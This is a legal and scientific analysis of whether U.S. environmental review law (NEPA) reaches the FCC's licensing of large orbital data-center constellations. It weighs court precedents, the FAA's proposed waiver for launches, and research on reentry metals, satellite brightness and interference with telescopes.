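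The exclusion does not contain the word "immediate", and elsewhere NEPA tells agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The Kansas decision is weak support for considering only immediate effects, because the court was discussing federal control. It said that independent acts by third parties "may be an effect of a federal action" but are not evidence of continuing federal control, which allows for effects that extend beyond that control. TechFreedom stressed that "effects" in the exclusion is a noun, so an agency has to look at where the impacts occur. Even under this reading, light that shines on the ground has effects there.

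Finally, the FCC dismissed the alleged effects inside the United States as indirect and speculative. It said that commenters had identified only "undefined, ambiguous potential effects to the atmosphere". On falling debris, it saw no causal connection between its debris rules and activity in the United States. But those rules exist to reduce the danger. The debris would come from satellites that a company launches under an FCC license, and the FCC does not explain in the draft why there is no causal connection between those launches and debris over the United States.

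The territorial argument is much stronger for some spacecraft than for others. Traditional television satellites, about 36,000 kilometers up, must move to a higher orbit when they retire, so they almost never return to Earth. The argument is stronger still for a probe sent to another planet. The FCC could have limited its exemption to cases like these, but it exempted all space operations, including low-orbit constellations whose satellites burn up in the atmosphere.

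### The exchange over SpaceX's application

Six months before that draft, the two sides had argued about the exclusion in the proceeding on SpaceX's million satellites. The FCC had set filing deadlines of March 6 for comments and petitions, March 16 for SpaceX's response, and March 23 for replies.

On March 6, Whitehouse and colleagues filed their comment on whether NEPA applied to the license. They raised the effects of artificial light on people, plants and animals in the United States, as well as effects on wilderness and Native American religious sites.

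SpaceX argued in a single paragraph that operating satellites in orbit, "including deorbit", was "inarguably extraterritorial", citing the 2023 exclusion and Article II of the treaty. Including deorbit was the boldest part of the claim, because a satellite that leaves orbit ends up in the Earth's atmosphere. SpaceX also suggested that the D.C. Circuit had affirmed earlier conclusions that NEPA does not apply, but the court left that question open in the Starlink cases, though several judges asked about it at a hearing in December 2023.

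Most of SpaceX's argument was a fallback in case NEPA did apply. It said that the FCC and the courts had already rejected the arguments about each of four alleged harms: reflected sunlight, particles from burning satellites, collisions, and rocket launches. Elsewhere in the filing, SpaceX called questions about the atmosphere reasonable and promised to start with far fewer satellites so that it could "monitor actual effects". That offer fits poorly with the claim that all the effects are outside the United States, although SpaceX could say that offering to study an effect does not concede that the effect exists. SpaceX also argued that the FCC should approve the system partly because it would save water and reduce pollution on the ground, which fits poorly with the same claim.

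PEER's reply of March 23 focused on the word "entirely". It argued that Congress had excluded only decisions whose effects are all outside US jurisdiction, not activities abroad that have effects at home. SpaceX had described disruption to wildlife and human sleep cycles as "potential secondary effects". PEER objected that many such effects would happen directly and "in real time".

PEER also argued that a changed view of the sky is an environmental effect. NEPA's statement of purpose includes "esthetically and culturally pleasing surroundings", and SpaceX wanted to add a million moving points of light to a sky with about 5,000 visible stars. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit required a full impact statement for a power line across the James River in Virginia, largely because of its effect on historic views.

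PEER was less convincing when it suggested that metal from burning satellites could disturb the Earth's magnetic field and so disorient migrating birds. Several steps in that argument are uncertain, and claims like it make it easier for the FCC to call the whole case vague.

### The Antarctica case

Courts have already considered whether NEPA applies outside US borders. The most useful precedent for the FCC's opponents is the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Massey* (1993). The National Science Foundation, which runs the US research stations in Antarctica, planned to burn food waste at its McMurdo Station. The Environmental Defense Fund sued to make the agency study the effects. A district court dismissed the case, ruling that NEPA did not apply in Antarctica.

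The appeals court disagreed. Chief Judge Mikva reasoned that NEPA regulates how federal agencies make decisions, which they do "almost exclusively in this country", so applying it to the incinerator was not really applying US law abroad. The court also considered that Antarctica has no sovereign, that the United States has "a great measure of legislative control" there, and that a review would not cause serious problems for foreign policy. It remarked that people frequently compare Antarctica to outer space.

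Satellite licensing is similar in that the FCC makes its decisions in Washington and no country has sovereignty in orbit. But the Foundation ran its own Antarctic station, while the FCC licenses private companies. TechFreedom also argues that the United States has much less control over space than over its part of Antarctica.

Two later decisions in 1993 also weakened the *Massey* precedent. In *Smith v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a different federal law, which governs claims against the government, does not apply in Antarctica. In a decision reprinted by the Environmental Law Reporter (1994), a district court refused to extend *Massey* to US military bases in Japan because *Massey* had "involved the unique status of Antarctica".

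The larger problem is that the *Massey* court relied heavily on where the agency made its decision, while the 2023 exclusion depends on where the effects are. If the smoke from McMurdo Station in Antarctica affected only that continent, the exclusion would probably cover the same project today, unless "jurisdiction" includes places that the United States controls but does not own. *Massey* therefore helps opponents mainly with harms that stay in orbit, since they do not need it for light or debris that reaches the United States.

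### The Mozambique case

The best precedent for the FCC is *Friends of the Earth U.S. v. Export-Import Bank of the United States* (2026), which the D.C. Circuit decided six weeks after the petition. The bank, a federal agency that finances American exports, had agreed to lend up to $5 billion for a natural gas project in northern Mozambique. Work stopped in 2021 after insurgents attacked a nearby town. In March 2025, the bank approved a new loan schedule so the project could restart. Two environmental groups sued, arguing among other things that the bank should have done a new environmental review.

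The groups said the project would affect the United States as well as Mozambique, because it would emit the equivalent of 13 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year. They asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the loan while the case continued, and a district court refused.

On August 18, the appeals court upheld the refusal. Judge Childs wrote that the project was "located entirely overseas" and that its environmental consequences would be felt there. The project's possible contribution to climate change in the United States did not change the court's conclusion. The court required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between the bank's decision and effects inside the country, and the groups had not shown one "on the present record".

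This decision limits the arguments opponents can base on the word "entirely". Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, so some of the effect of any gas project reaches the United States, but the court did not treat that as enough to defeat the exclusion. An effect inside the country defeats it only if the agency's decision is a close enough cause of that effect.

But the decision is narrower than the FCC made it sound. In its draft, the FCC quoted the court as holding that a claim of indirect domestic effects "does not suffice" to bring a project under NEPA. The court had written that the claim "alone does not suffice", and then looked for evidence of a closer connection. The court was also deciding only whether the groups were likely to win, based on the evidence available early in the case.

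A satellite constellation resembles the gas project in that a federal agency approves a private activity outside the country, and some of the effects reach the country through the atmosphere. But a satellite's effects often follow more directly from the approval. Gas has most of its effect on the climate only after other people decide to sell and burn it, while a satellite reflects light and burns up without anyone else being involved. The court quoted the Supreme Court's instruction to focus on "the environmental effects of the project itself", and the reflected light and the burning up are both effects of the licensed satellites.

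### A collision in orbit

If two satellites collided 700 kilometers above the Pacific and left a cloud of debris, the effect would be in space and the exclusion would apply under the FCC's reading. The critics' emphasis on the word "entirely" does not help their case if no effect reaches the United States.

Opponents would have to argue that jurisdiction includes American satellites, using Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty and perhaps the Antarctica case. Even then, a broken satellite may not count as an environmental effect. In the 2022 Starlink case, the D.C. Circuit did not accept that congestion in space had caused Viasat an environmental injury. The FCC should win on this point unless opponents can show that the collision would also have effects on the ground.

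### A fragment landing on a US house

If a piece of a satellite falls through a roof in Ohio, the effect is in US territory, so the FCC would have to argue that the damage is too remote from its license. The satellite's reentry directly causes the damage, but the company, not the FCC, decides how to dispose of the satellite.

The FCC limits each satellite's casualty risk to 1 in 10,000 worldwide, which makes it hard to call such damage unforeseeable. The FCC noted in its draft that the United States makes up 1.867 percent of the Earth's surface. If the risk were spread evenly, a satellite just meeting the limit would have about a 1 in 540,000 chance of causing a casualty in the United States.

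That risk is tiny for one satellite, but 200,000 such reentries a year would cause about 0.37 casualties a year in the United States, or roughly one every three years. The true figure depends on where people live, on the satellites' orbits, and on how completely they burn up. A low risk is a reason to find, in an environmental assessment, that an effect is not significant, but the effect would still occur in the United States. The FCC would have a much better claim that this effect was extraterritorial if a company could steer every surviving piece into a remote ocean.

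### Reflected light over a national park

The critics' case is strongest on jurisdiction. Sunlight reflected off a satellite 700 kilometers overhead reaches the ground in a few thousandths of a second and changes what visitors to the park see, without any other company or government having to act. If a federal agency licensed a floodlight just inside Canada and the operator pointed it at Montana, it would be odd to say that the effects were entirely in Canada.

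The FCC could answer that sunlight is natural, and it has questioned whether a reflection from an object in space counts as light pollution under NEPA. But these objections concern the kind of effect rather than where it occurs. The National Park Service has a policy on managing "lightscapes", which suggests that it regards a dark sky as part of a park's environment.

The D.C. Circuit's 2024 Starlink decision also makes it harder to argue that light from satellites is too remote from the FCC's licensing to be reviewed under NEPA. To let DarkSky sue over brighter skies, the court had to connect that harm to the FCC's license. The test for standing to sue is not identical to NEPA's, but it would be strange if a connection close enough for standing were too remote for environmental review.

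SpaceX says it aims to keep its data-center satellites barely visible even under the darkest skies. If SpaceX succeeded, the FCC might be able to find that the light was insignificant, but the agency would first have to accept that the light had an effect in the park to assess.

### Metal particles in the stratosphere

Metal particles from burning satellites can drift down into the stratosphere and spread around the world, so some end up above the United States, in air under US control. In the same draft, the FCC relied on "exclusive federal sovereignty over airspace" to explain why it reviews tall towers.

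On a literal reading of "entirely", critics would win, because a worldwide effect includes the United States. But the gas project's emissions also had a worldwide effect, and the Mozambique decision helps the FCC most on this point. Judge Randolph, who wrote separately because he thought the groups had no right to sue over NEPA, listed the uncertainties between the loan and any harm in the United States: how energy markets would respond, what foreign buyers would decide, how foreign facilities would operate, how the gases would spread, and how the climate would react.

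For satellites, the first three uncertainties mostly disappear. A company knows what its satellites are made of and roughly how many will come down each year, so it could estimate how much metal they will release. The other two remain in a slightly different form, as uncertainty about where the particles go and how they affect ozone and temperature. PEER conceded in March that these effects "are not well understood".

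A court that followed the Mozambique decision could therefore rule either way on the particles, depending on the evidence. If opponents offered only general warnings about the atmosphere, the court would probably side with the FCC. They would have a better chance with measurements of the metal and a credible model of its effects above the United States.

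## Must the constellations be studied together?

If a court rejected both of the FCC's reasons for exempting satellites from NEPA, the FCC could still try to review each constellation separately, and might find that each of the smaller ones adds little to what is already in orbit. The petitioners want a single study instead. They rely mainly on the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, and their main obstacle is the 2025 *Seven County* decision.

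### What *Kleppe* decided

*Kleppe* was about coal in the Northern Great Plains, which cover parts of Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. The Interior Department issued the leases there and approved the mining plans. It had prepared an impact statement on its national coal program and another on one basin in Wyoming, but the Sierra Club and other groups sued for a statement covering the whole region.

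The Court ruled against them, holding that NEPA requires a statement only when an agency has a proposal, and the department had studied the region without proposing any plan for it. The groups also argued that the individual mining projects were too closely related to study separately. The Court agreed that when several proposals with "cumulative or synergistic environmental impact" are pending before an agency at once, the agency must consider their consequences together. But it left the department to decide which proposals to group and how large an area to cover, and found that the department's choice of a smaller area was not arbitrary.

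DarkSky International, Environment America, and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility quote the passage about considering proposals together, but leave out the words "upon a region", which come right after "impact". In *Kleppe*, the region connected the mines. The nearest equivalent for satellites is a band of altitudes, and all four data-center applications include orbits between 700 and 850 kilometers.

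The petitioners have a better case than the Sierra Club had, because the four companies had filed applications. But *Kleppe* weakens their argument for including other projects in the study, because under that ruling a company's plans are not yet a proposal before the agency. When the petitioners filed, Google had not applied for a license, and Reflect Orbital had applied for only one satellite.

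### What the 2023 amendments added

The 2023 amendments allow programmatic reviews but do not require them. They provide that "when an agency prepares" a programmatic document, it "may rely" on that document's analysis when it later reviews related actions. The petitioners accurately describe the amendments as "explicitly authorizing" these reviews, and rely on *Kleppe* to argue that the reviews are required.

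The new definition does help them in one respect. It lets a programmatic document cover a "group of related actions" as well as a policy, program or plan, so the FCC could prepare one even though it has no official program for orbital data centers.

The petitioners list five recent examples of programmatic reviews, including NASA's study of its plan to bring samples back from Mars and the Agriculture Department's study of its rules on genetically engineered organisms. In all five, the agency was studying its own plan, program or rules. The examples show that agencies can manage large joint reviews, but they don't show that the law requires agencies to combine applications from competing companies.

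The petitioners' closest precedents come from the federal appeals court in San Francisco. In a 1998 case, it required the Forest Service to study several timber sales together because they were foreseeable, in the same area, announced at the same time, and part of one strategy. But SpaceX and Blue Origin have no common strategy. The court also relied on Council on Environmental Quality regulations that directed agencies to group "connected", "cumulative" and "similar" actions. The council has since rescinded those regulations.

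### The Utah railway

*Seven County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. A coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new rail lines, for permission to build it. The board prepared an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The board noted that the railway could lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not fully study the effects of either. It approved the line in 2021.

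Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit threw out the approval, partly because it held that the board should have studied the foreseeable increase in drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025. Justice Kavanaugh, who had dissented in the 2008 case about birds and towers, wrote the opinion for five justices.

One of the opinion's two main holdings concerns which effects an agency must study. NEPA directs the agency to study the "proposed action", which Kavanaugh read as the project at hand. If that project might lead someone else to build or expand a separate project, the agency does not have to study the separate project's effects, even if it can foresee them. The board was approving a railway and had no authority over oil wells or refineries. Kavanaugh wrote that a separate project breaks the chain of "proximate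 causation", the legal test for whether a consequence is direct enough to hold someone responsible for it.

Effects that come from the project itself can fall within NEPA even when they occur far away. Kavanaugh gave the examples of runoff that harms fish many miles downriver and emissions that pollute places downwind.

The other holding is that courts should defer to an agency's choices about how much detail is useful in a study, how far to follow indirect effects, and whether to include other projects, as long as those choices fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Even if the study is flawed, a judge does not necessarily have to cancel the project's approval, unless there is reason to think the agency would have rejected the project after a better study.

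Justice Sotomayor and two other justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. They thought the board could ignore the drilling and refining because the law did not let it reject a railway over what other people did with the oil.

### How the FCC removed "cumulatively"

In its September draft, the FCC deleted "cumulatively" from its presumption that its actions have no significant effect. It wanted to match the 2023 definition of a categorical exclusion, which does not use the word. Two wireless industry groups, CTIA and WISPA, supported the change.

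The state attorneys general objected that cumulative effects also "occur as a result of the agency's decision" and are foreseeable. They argued that NEPA does not let an agency ignore a whole type of foreseeable effect just because it is cumulative. The FCC replied that their argument depended on guidance the council had issued in 1997, long before the amendments, and quoted *Seven County* on separate projects. It concluded that it must study individual projects, but not "the cumulative effects of multiple projects" that lack a close causal connection to the one under review.

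That reply doesn't deal with *Kleppe*, which interpreted the statute itself rather than the council's guidance. The Supreme Court's 2025 railway decision did not overrule *Kleppe*, and it did not involve several applications pending before the same agency.

The FCC also conceded that when it reviews a project, it will "take into account the existing condition of the environment". For example, a factory may apply to discharge waste into a river that is already so polluted that a small addition would kill the fish. An agency following the FCC's approach would count the pollution already in the river, but not the waste from a second factory that had applied the same week.

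The deletion matters for satellites only if a court brings them back under NEPA. In that case, the deletion would weaken the petitioners' argument against using the exclusion.

### One company's million satellites

SpaceX filed a single application for up to a million satellites, and the FCC granted a single license. The satellites' combined effect is therefore the effect of the project at hand, and *Seven County* gives the FCC no reason to examine them one at a time. The deletion of "cumulatively" does not give it a reason either, because the FCC still says it must evaluate the impact of an individual project.

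Morgan Lewis suggested that opponents could compare particles from satellite reentries to Kavanaugh's example of emissions traveling downwind. The comparison is a good one because the particles come from the licensed satellites, even if they end up far from where the satellites operated. The calculation should also include replacements. If each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in orbit for 15 years would take about three million satellites.

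The FCC could still limit the study. It could reasonably decide that SpaceX was unlikely to build all one million satellites, or that the science did not justify a detailed forecast. Courts would probably defer to those decisions if the FCC explained them.

A company might also avoid a study of its full plans by applying in stages. The FCC licensed only part of Starlink's second generation in 2022, and gave less weight to a report on the whole system. When it licensed Reflect Orbital's mirror in July 2026, it noted that the application was for one demonstration satellite, not a commercial constellation. *Seven County* makes reviewing in stages easier to defend, since a later stage can look like a separate future project. But if the company has already applied for the whole system, as SpaceX had for Starlink, opponents can argue that the rest is still a pending proposal under *Kleppe*.

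### Several companies' constellations

It is harder to say whether the FCC must study all four constellations together. Its argument from *Seven County* is that Starcloud's satellites are a separate project because licensing SpaceX does not cause Starcloud to launch anything.

The petitioners can answer that the railway board had no power over drilling or refining, while the FCC licenses all four constellations. *Kleppe* also concerns a different problem, which is what an agency must do when several related proposals are before it, whether or not one of them causes the others. The FCC already considers competing systems together in its processing rounds.

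A joint study would make little difference to the estimate for SpaceX, whose million satellites are 86 percent of the proposed total. Adding the other three constellations would increase the number of satellites by only 16 percent. A joint study would matter much more for the smaller applicants. Cowboy Space's 20,000 satellites are less than 2 percent of the total, and the FCC could more easily call their effects insignificant if it studied them alone.

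Some effects also grow faster than the number of satellites. If two companies each put 10,000 satellites into the same band of altitudes, each fleet contains about 50 million pairs of satellites that could in principle collide. Another 100 million pairs have one satellite from each company, and separate studies of the two fleets would miss all of them. Adding up separate reviews can therefore understate a shared risk, although the number of pairs does not predict the number of collisions, because operators steer their satellites to avoid them. The difficulty for the petitioners is that the FCC can call this effect extraterritorial more easily than any other, because the collisions would happen in space.

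Timing is another problem, because *Kleppe* applies to proposals that are pending at the same time, and SpaceX's application has not been pending since November 25. If the FCC later reviewed Starcloud's 88,000 satellites, it would count SpaceX's satellites already in orbit as part of the existing environment. It might not count the hundreds of thousands authorized but not yet launched. An agency that approves the largest project first can therefore understate the combined effects in each later review.

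The petitioners have a reasonable argument that the FCC must consider the remaining applications together, but a weaker one that it must do so in a single programmatic statement. *Kleppe* left the scope of a study largely to the agency, and *Seven County* strengthened that deference. The FCC might satisfy a court by including the other constellations in each individual review. Its position would be weaker if it refused to consider them at all, since in *Kleppe* the Interior Department had at least studied the national program and one of the basins.

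### Rocket launches

Satellites have to be launched, so a constellation leads to launches more certainly than a railway leads to new oil wells. But the FAA licenses the launches, and Kavanaugh wrote that agencies need not analyze projects over which they have no regulatory authority. The FCC says in its draft that NEPA does not give it authority "superseding the FAA's".

Opponents could point out that the FCC can prevent the launches by refusing to license the satellites. That would distinguish the case from the situation Sotomayor described, in which the board could not use the oil as a reason to reject the railway. The FCC would answer that its public-interest power covers communications, not rocket exhaust. On this point, the FCC has the better argument under *Seven County*, provided the FAA does its own review.

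The FAA's reviews generally cover a set number of launches of a particular rocket from a particular site, and deal with matters such as noise, wildlife and air pollution. In 2025, for example, the FAA assessed up to 25 Starship launches a year from Boca Chica, Texas. If each rocket carried 100 data-center satellites, replacing 200,000 a year would take 2,000 launches. The petitioners say the FAA has not done a programmatic review of orbital data centers either.

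The FAA may soon do much less environmental review of launches. President Trump's Executive Order 14335 of August 13, 2025, *Enabling Competition in the Commercial Space Industry*, directed the Transportation Department, which includes the FAA, to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch and reentry licenses. The order also required the department to determine which of its activities fall outside NEPA, according to *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches*.

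The FAA announced its response in *LIFTOFF* (2026) on July 28, 2026, and published the proposed rule two days later. The rule (FAA, 2026) would waive requirements under 13 laws, including NEPA, the Endangered Species Act and the Clean Air Act, for launch and reentry licenses, launch and reentry sites, and experimental permits. The waiver would apply to covered licenses in general, so the FAA would not have to justify it for each rocket.

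The FAA relies on the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984, which lets the Transportation Department waive a legal requirement for a license if the requirement is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy interests. The department must first consult the agency responsible for that requirement. Space Daily's *When the FAA proposed letting commercial rocket licenses bypass specified requirements* (2026) reported that the proposal also cites *Seven County*. That decision is of limited help because it concerned how much an agency must study, not whether it can stop studying launches altogether.

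The FAA had received more than 10,000 comments by August 7, over three weeks before the deadline. Earthjustice (2026), writing for conservation groups, argued that the proposal contradicts the plain language of the waiver provision. In *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*, Scherer (2026) called ending NEPA review of launches a "necessary reform" but criticized the FAA for proposing the same waiver for every site without a risk-based approach supported by evidence. As of early December, the FAA had not announced a final rule.

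### Who reviews the whole mission?

No agency currently studies a constellation's launches, operation and reentries together. The work is divided as follows:

| Stage | Agency | Environmental review under NEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | FAA | Required now; the FAA has proposed to waive it |
| Operation in orbit | FCC | None, since the September 2026 order |
| Controlled reentry of an intact spacecraft | FAA | Required now; the FAA has proposed to waive it |
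| Burning up in the atmosphere | FCC, through its debris rules | None; the rules limit the danger to people on the ground |

When a project needs approval from several agencies, one agency takes the lead under NEPA, and where practicable they all use a single document. But this procedure applies only after the lead agency finds that the project needs a study, and the FCC has decided that satellites do not need one.

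The FCC relied on the FAA's launch assessments in the 2024 Starlink case, but doing so would also become harder if the FAA's waiver takes effect. The FCC could still cite old assessments for the rockets and launch rates they covered, but the FAA would no longer have to prepare new ones for a much larger program.

Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) asks whether permission for one part of a mission amounts to government review of the whole. It notes that the 2025 executive order also directed the Commerce Department to create an approval process for space activities that existing rules do not clearly cover, which could include manufacturing in orbit. Orbital data centers may not qualify for that process because the FCC already licenses them.

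## What is known about the effects on Earth

No agency has to study the effects of a data-center constellation as a whole, so most of the evidence comes from astronomers, atmospheric scientists and government consultants. A NEPA review would have to establish whether each effect is reasonably foreseeable, could be significant, and reaches the United States. Researchers can predict the light from a constellation fairly well if they know how bright the satellites will be, but they know much less about how burned-up satellites affect the atmosphere.

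### Metal in the upper atmosphere

When a satellite reenters, the heat turns much of it into metal vapor, which condenses into tiny particles. The particles can drift down into the stratosphere, where the ozone layer is.

Early on February 19, 2025, the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket reentered the atmosphere over central Europe. About 20 hours later, Wing and colleagues (2026) used a laser instrument in northern Germany to measure roughly ten times the usual amount of lithium at an altitude of about 96 kilometers. They linked the lithium to the rocket stage.

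Murphy and colleagues (2023) flew instruments through the stratosphere on a NASA research aircraft and analyzed particles one at a time. About 10 percent of the larger sulfuric-acid particles contained aluminum and other metals from spacecraft. Some of the flights were over Alaska, so at least some of this metal reaches the air above the United States.

Spacecraft already bring more lithium, aluminum, copper and lead into the atmosphere than natural cosmic dust does, according to *Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (2026). The total is still small. *Optical and Radar Observations of the February 2025 Falcon 9 Upper-Stage Re-entry* (2026) puts it at about 1,600 metric tons a year, or 400 parts per trillion of the air between 50 and 70 kilometers up. Scientists worry more about the chemistry than the amount, because even a small amount of a catalyst can have a large effect.

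*Space Sustainability* (2026) reviews the possible harms. Aluminum oxide can help convert chlorine into forms that destroy ozone. Reentry also heats the surrounding air enough to make nitrogen oxides, which could slow the ozone layer's recovery. The particles absorb sunlight, so they may also cause warming. Scientists have hardly begun to study how some of the other metals, including chromium, nickel and copper, behave in the cold, dry stratosphere.

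Maloney and colleagues (2025), at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, simulated the effects of 10,000 metric tons of satellite material a year turning into aluminum oxide particles. In the simulation, parts of the upper atmosphere warmed by as much as 1.5°C, and the winds circling Antarctica slowed. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) reports that in one version, all the satellites came down above the equator, but the particles still gathered poleward of 30 degrees north and south, at altitudes of 10 to 30 kilometers. Those latitudes include most of the United States.

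The same simulation produced a weaker Antarctic ozone hole in spring, so opponents of the constellations can't cite it as simple proof of damage to the ozone layer. The simulation focused on how the particles absorb and release heat, and the chlorine chemistry could have the opposite effect on ozone.

A million data-center satellites would probably produce far more aluminum oxide than Maloney and colleagues simulated. An early Starlink satellite weighed about 260 kilograms. If 200,000 satellites of that weight reentered each year, they would bring down 52,000 metric tons, about 32 times the present amount. If aluminum made up 40 percent of each satellite, the share assumed in one of the projections that GAO collected in 2022, and all of it oxidized, the satellites would produce about 39,000 metric tons of oxide a year, because aluminum gains weight when it combines with oxygen. That is nearly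 four times the simulated amount.

The real figure could be lower, because some of the metal may fall as larger fragments or SpaceX may move some satellites to higher orbits instead. It could also be much higher, because the data-center satellites are far larger than the early Starlinks. SpaceX has told the FCC that its Starship rocket could eventually carry millions of tons a year into orbit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* points out that this is at least 100 times the amount in the simulation.

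SpaceX acknowledged gaps in the science. It promised to work with NASA and the National Science Foundation on better models, and to time some reentries so that scientists could measure them. Those measurements would be valuable, but they would come only after the FCC had licensed the constellation.

It is foreseeable on current evidence that the satellites would add metal to the air above the United States, but it is not known whether the consequences would be significant. Under the FCC's old rules, that uncertainty might have been enough to require an environmental assessment, though courts have not ruled consistently on this.

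### Rocket exhaust

At 100 satellites per rocket, keeping SpaceX's constellation at full size would take 2,000 launches a year, several times the number of orbital launches worldwide in 2025. Rocket soot absorbs sunlight and warms the stratosphere, which can reduce ozone. The projection in GAO's 2022 survey gives only a rough idea of the size of these effects.

SpaceX responds that Starship is fully reusable, which it says lowers carbon emissions per ton launched, reduces manufacturing, and leaves no upper stage to burn up in the atmosphere. The last point is an advantage over the Falcon 9, whose upper stage produced the lithium plume in 2025. But SpaceX's response doesn't address soot, and the total impact could still rise, even with a lower impact per ton, if SpaceX launches far more tons.

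### Satellites visible to the naked eye

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes. Brighter objects have lower magnitudes, and a difference of five magnitudes is a factor of 100 in brightness. The International Astronomical Union recommends that satellites be fainter than magnitude 7, roughly the limit of what people can see under perfect conditions.

In *Rings in the Sky*, Boley, Lawler and Rein (2026) calculated how many data-center satellites people would see from different latitudes. They treated each satellite as a plain sphere that reflects a fifth of the light hitting it, with a cross-section of 800 square meters, the size SpaceX gave the FCC. This model is crude, but the same method matched the average brightness of Starlink satellites in 2020 and 2021.

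By one estimate, at 6 p.m. on a winter evening at 30 degrees north, about the latitude of New Orleans, about 79,000 of SpaceX's satellites would be brighter than magnitude 5 and at least 10 degrees above the horizon. Blue Origin's system would add 6,000, and an hour later Cowboy Space's would add 1,500. Only about 470 stars would be that bright and that high, fewer than the visible satellites from any one of the three systems.

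These totals are somewhat high for SpaceX because Boley and colleagues used the company's table of orbits, which added up to 1,198,120 satellites, although SpaceX was asking for one million. On the other hand, they assumed an area of 800 square meters per satellite. SpaceX has since mentioned satellites of 1,500 square meters, and Cowboy Space's would be several times larger than 800.

The effect also depends on place and season. At middle latitudes, the satellites in dawn-dusk orbits are high in the sky around 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., so people would mostly see them in winter, when those hours are dark. The satellites that SpaceX plans to fly at 30 degrees to the equator would appear over the southern states but would stay low on the horizon, or below it, along the Canadian border. North of 60 degrees latitude, which includes most of Alaska, part of the ring of dawn-dusk satellites would be visible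 throughout the long winter night.

Light from satellites over New Orleans or Alaska plainly reaches the United States. Whether its effect would be significant depends mostly on how bright the satellites turn out to be. In the calculation for SpaceX, about two thirds of the visible satellites are brighter than magnitude 3. A satellite at magnitude 3 would have to be made about 40 times dimmer to reach magnitude 7. If SpaceX dimmed the whole fleet to magnitude 7, people would see almost none of the satellites.

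Hainaut (2026), in *Large or bright satellite constellations*, tried values in between. Hainaut, an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory, assumed that each satellite would have magnitude 5, 6 or 7 at a distance of 550 kilometers. At magnitude 5, people at the observatory's site in Chile could see close to 2,000 satellites and 4,000 to 5,000 stars one hour after sunset. That is far fewer satellites than Boley and colleagues found, mainly because Hainaut's are dimmer. Hainaut also spread the dawn-dusk satellites more evenly around the Earth.

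SpaceX says it is designing the satellites from the start to be dim, with a goal of magnitude 7. It is testing ways to shade their bodies, radiators and solar panels or tilt them away from observers, and it is refining computer models that predict how bright the satellites will look from the ground.

SpaceX may not manage to make its data-center satellites as faint as astronomers recommend. Most satellites in today's large constellations are brighter than magnitude 7, despite years of work by SpaceX and others, and the data-center satellites need much bigger solar panels and radiators. The recommended limit is also stricter for higher orbits, because a distant satellite crosses the sky more slowly and so leaves more light on each part of a telescope's detector. At 1,000 kilometers, the limit is about magnitude 7.65 rather than 7. SpaceX also told the FCC that the agency has no jurisdiction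 to require it to limit its satellites' brightness.

Some of the more dramatic descriptions of orbital data centers are about designs other than SpaceX's. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) considers structures kilometers across, many times the size of SpaceX's satellites. They would briefly hide stars and even a crescent moon as they passed.

### Telescopes

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which the US government funds, has the largest camera ever built for astronomy. It repeatedly images wide areas of sky, so it is especially likely to photograph satellites. Jangid, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Orbital Data Centers on the NSF-DOE Vera C. Rubin*, simulated a year of Rubin observations with 998,240 SpaceX satellites in orbit. They took the orbits from the company's filings and modeled each satellite as a scaled-up Starlink with a large solar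 panel and a radiator.

On average, about 20 percent of the telescope's exposures contained at least one sunlit satellite, rising to 80 percent on the worst nights. A typical satellite had a magnitude of about 6, but sunlight glinting off its solar panels sometimes brightened it to between 2 and 4. Near twilight, satellite streaks spoiled an average of 5 to 10 percent of the pixels in a night's images, and one image lost 96 percent. Astronomers use those hours to look for asteroids that might come close to the Earth, so the losses affect more than pure research.

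Hainaut also estimated losses at Rubin and found that they rise sharply if the satellites are one magnitude brighter. With a million satellites at magnitude 7, the telescope would lose 1 to 3 percent of its field of view about an hour and a half after sunset. At magnitude 6, it would lose 39 percent looking straight up and all of it in the worst direction Hainaut tested. A satellite that is too bright overloads the camera and leaves false copies of its streak elsewhere in the image. Hainaut counted those copies as losses, while Jangid and colleagues mostly counted the streaks themselves, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

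The traditional camera that Hainaut studied, on Europe's Very Large Telescope, does not have this problem, but it takes longer exposures. It would lose 6 to 16 percent of its view even if every satellite met the magnitude 7 target. The observatory normally accepts losses of about 3 percent from equipment failures. Hainaut concluded that losses would stay near that level only if there were fewer than about 100,000 satellites in total, all of them dim.

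The two studies give very different estimates of how much satellites would brighten the background sky. Hainaut found that atmospheric scattering of light from a million satellites would add less than 1 percent to the sky's natural brightness, even if the satellites were at magnitude 5. Jangid and colleagues found increases of more than 1,000 percent near twilight. They assumed some much brighter satellites and looked at an earlier part of the evening, but that may not account for the whole difference. A reviewer would need to find out the reason before relying on either figure.

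The telescope studies have a limitation in a NEPA case because both observatories are in Chile. The spoiled images would therefore be outside US territory, even though American taxpayers paid for much of Rubin. But the petitioners cite a 2022 study by Mróz and colleagues, who found a sharp rise in the number of images with Starlink trails at the Zwicky Transient Facility, a telescope in California. A review could apply Jangid and colleagues' type of simulation to observatories in Arizona, California and Hawaii.

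Satellites can also interfere with telescopes in space. Borlaff and colleagues (2025) simulated the effect of 560,000 satellites, about half the number the four data-center companies have proposed. In the simulation, satellites crossed about 40 percent of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and more than 96 percent of those from three other telescopes. The FCC could call these effects extraterritorial more easily than any other effects on astronomy.

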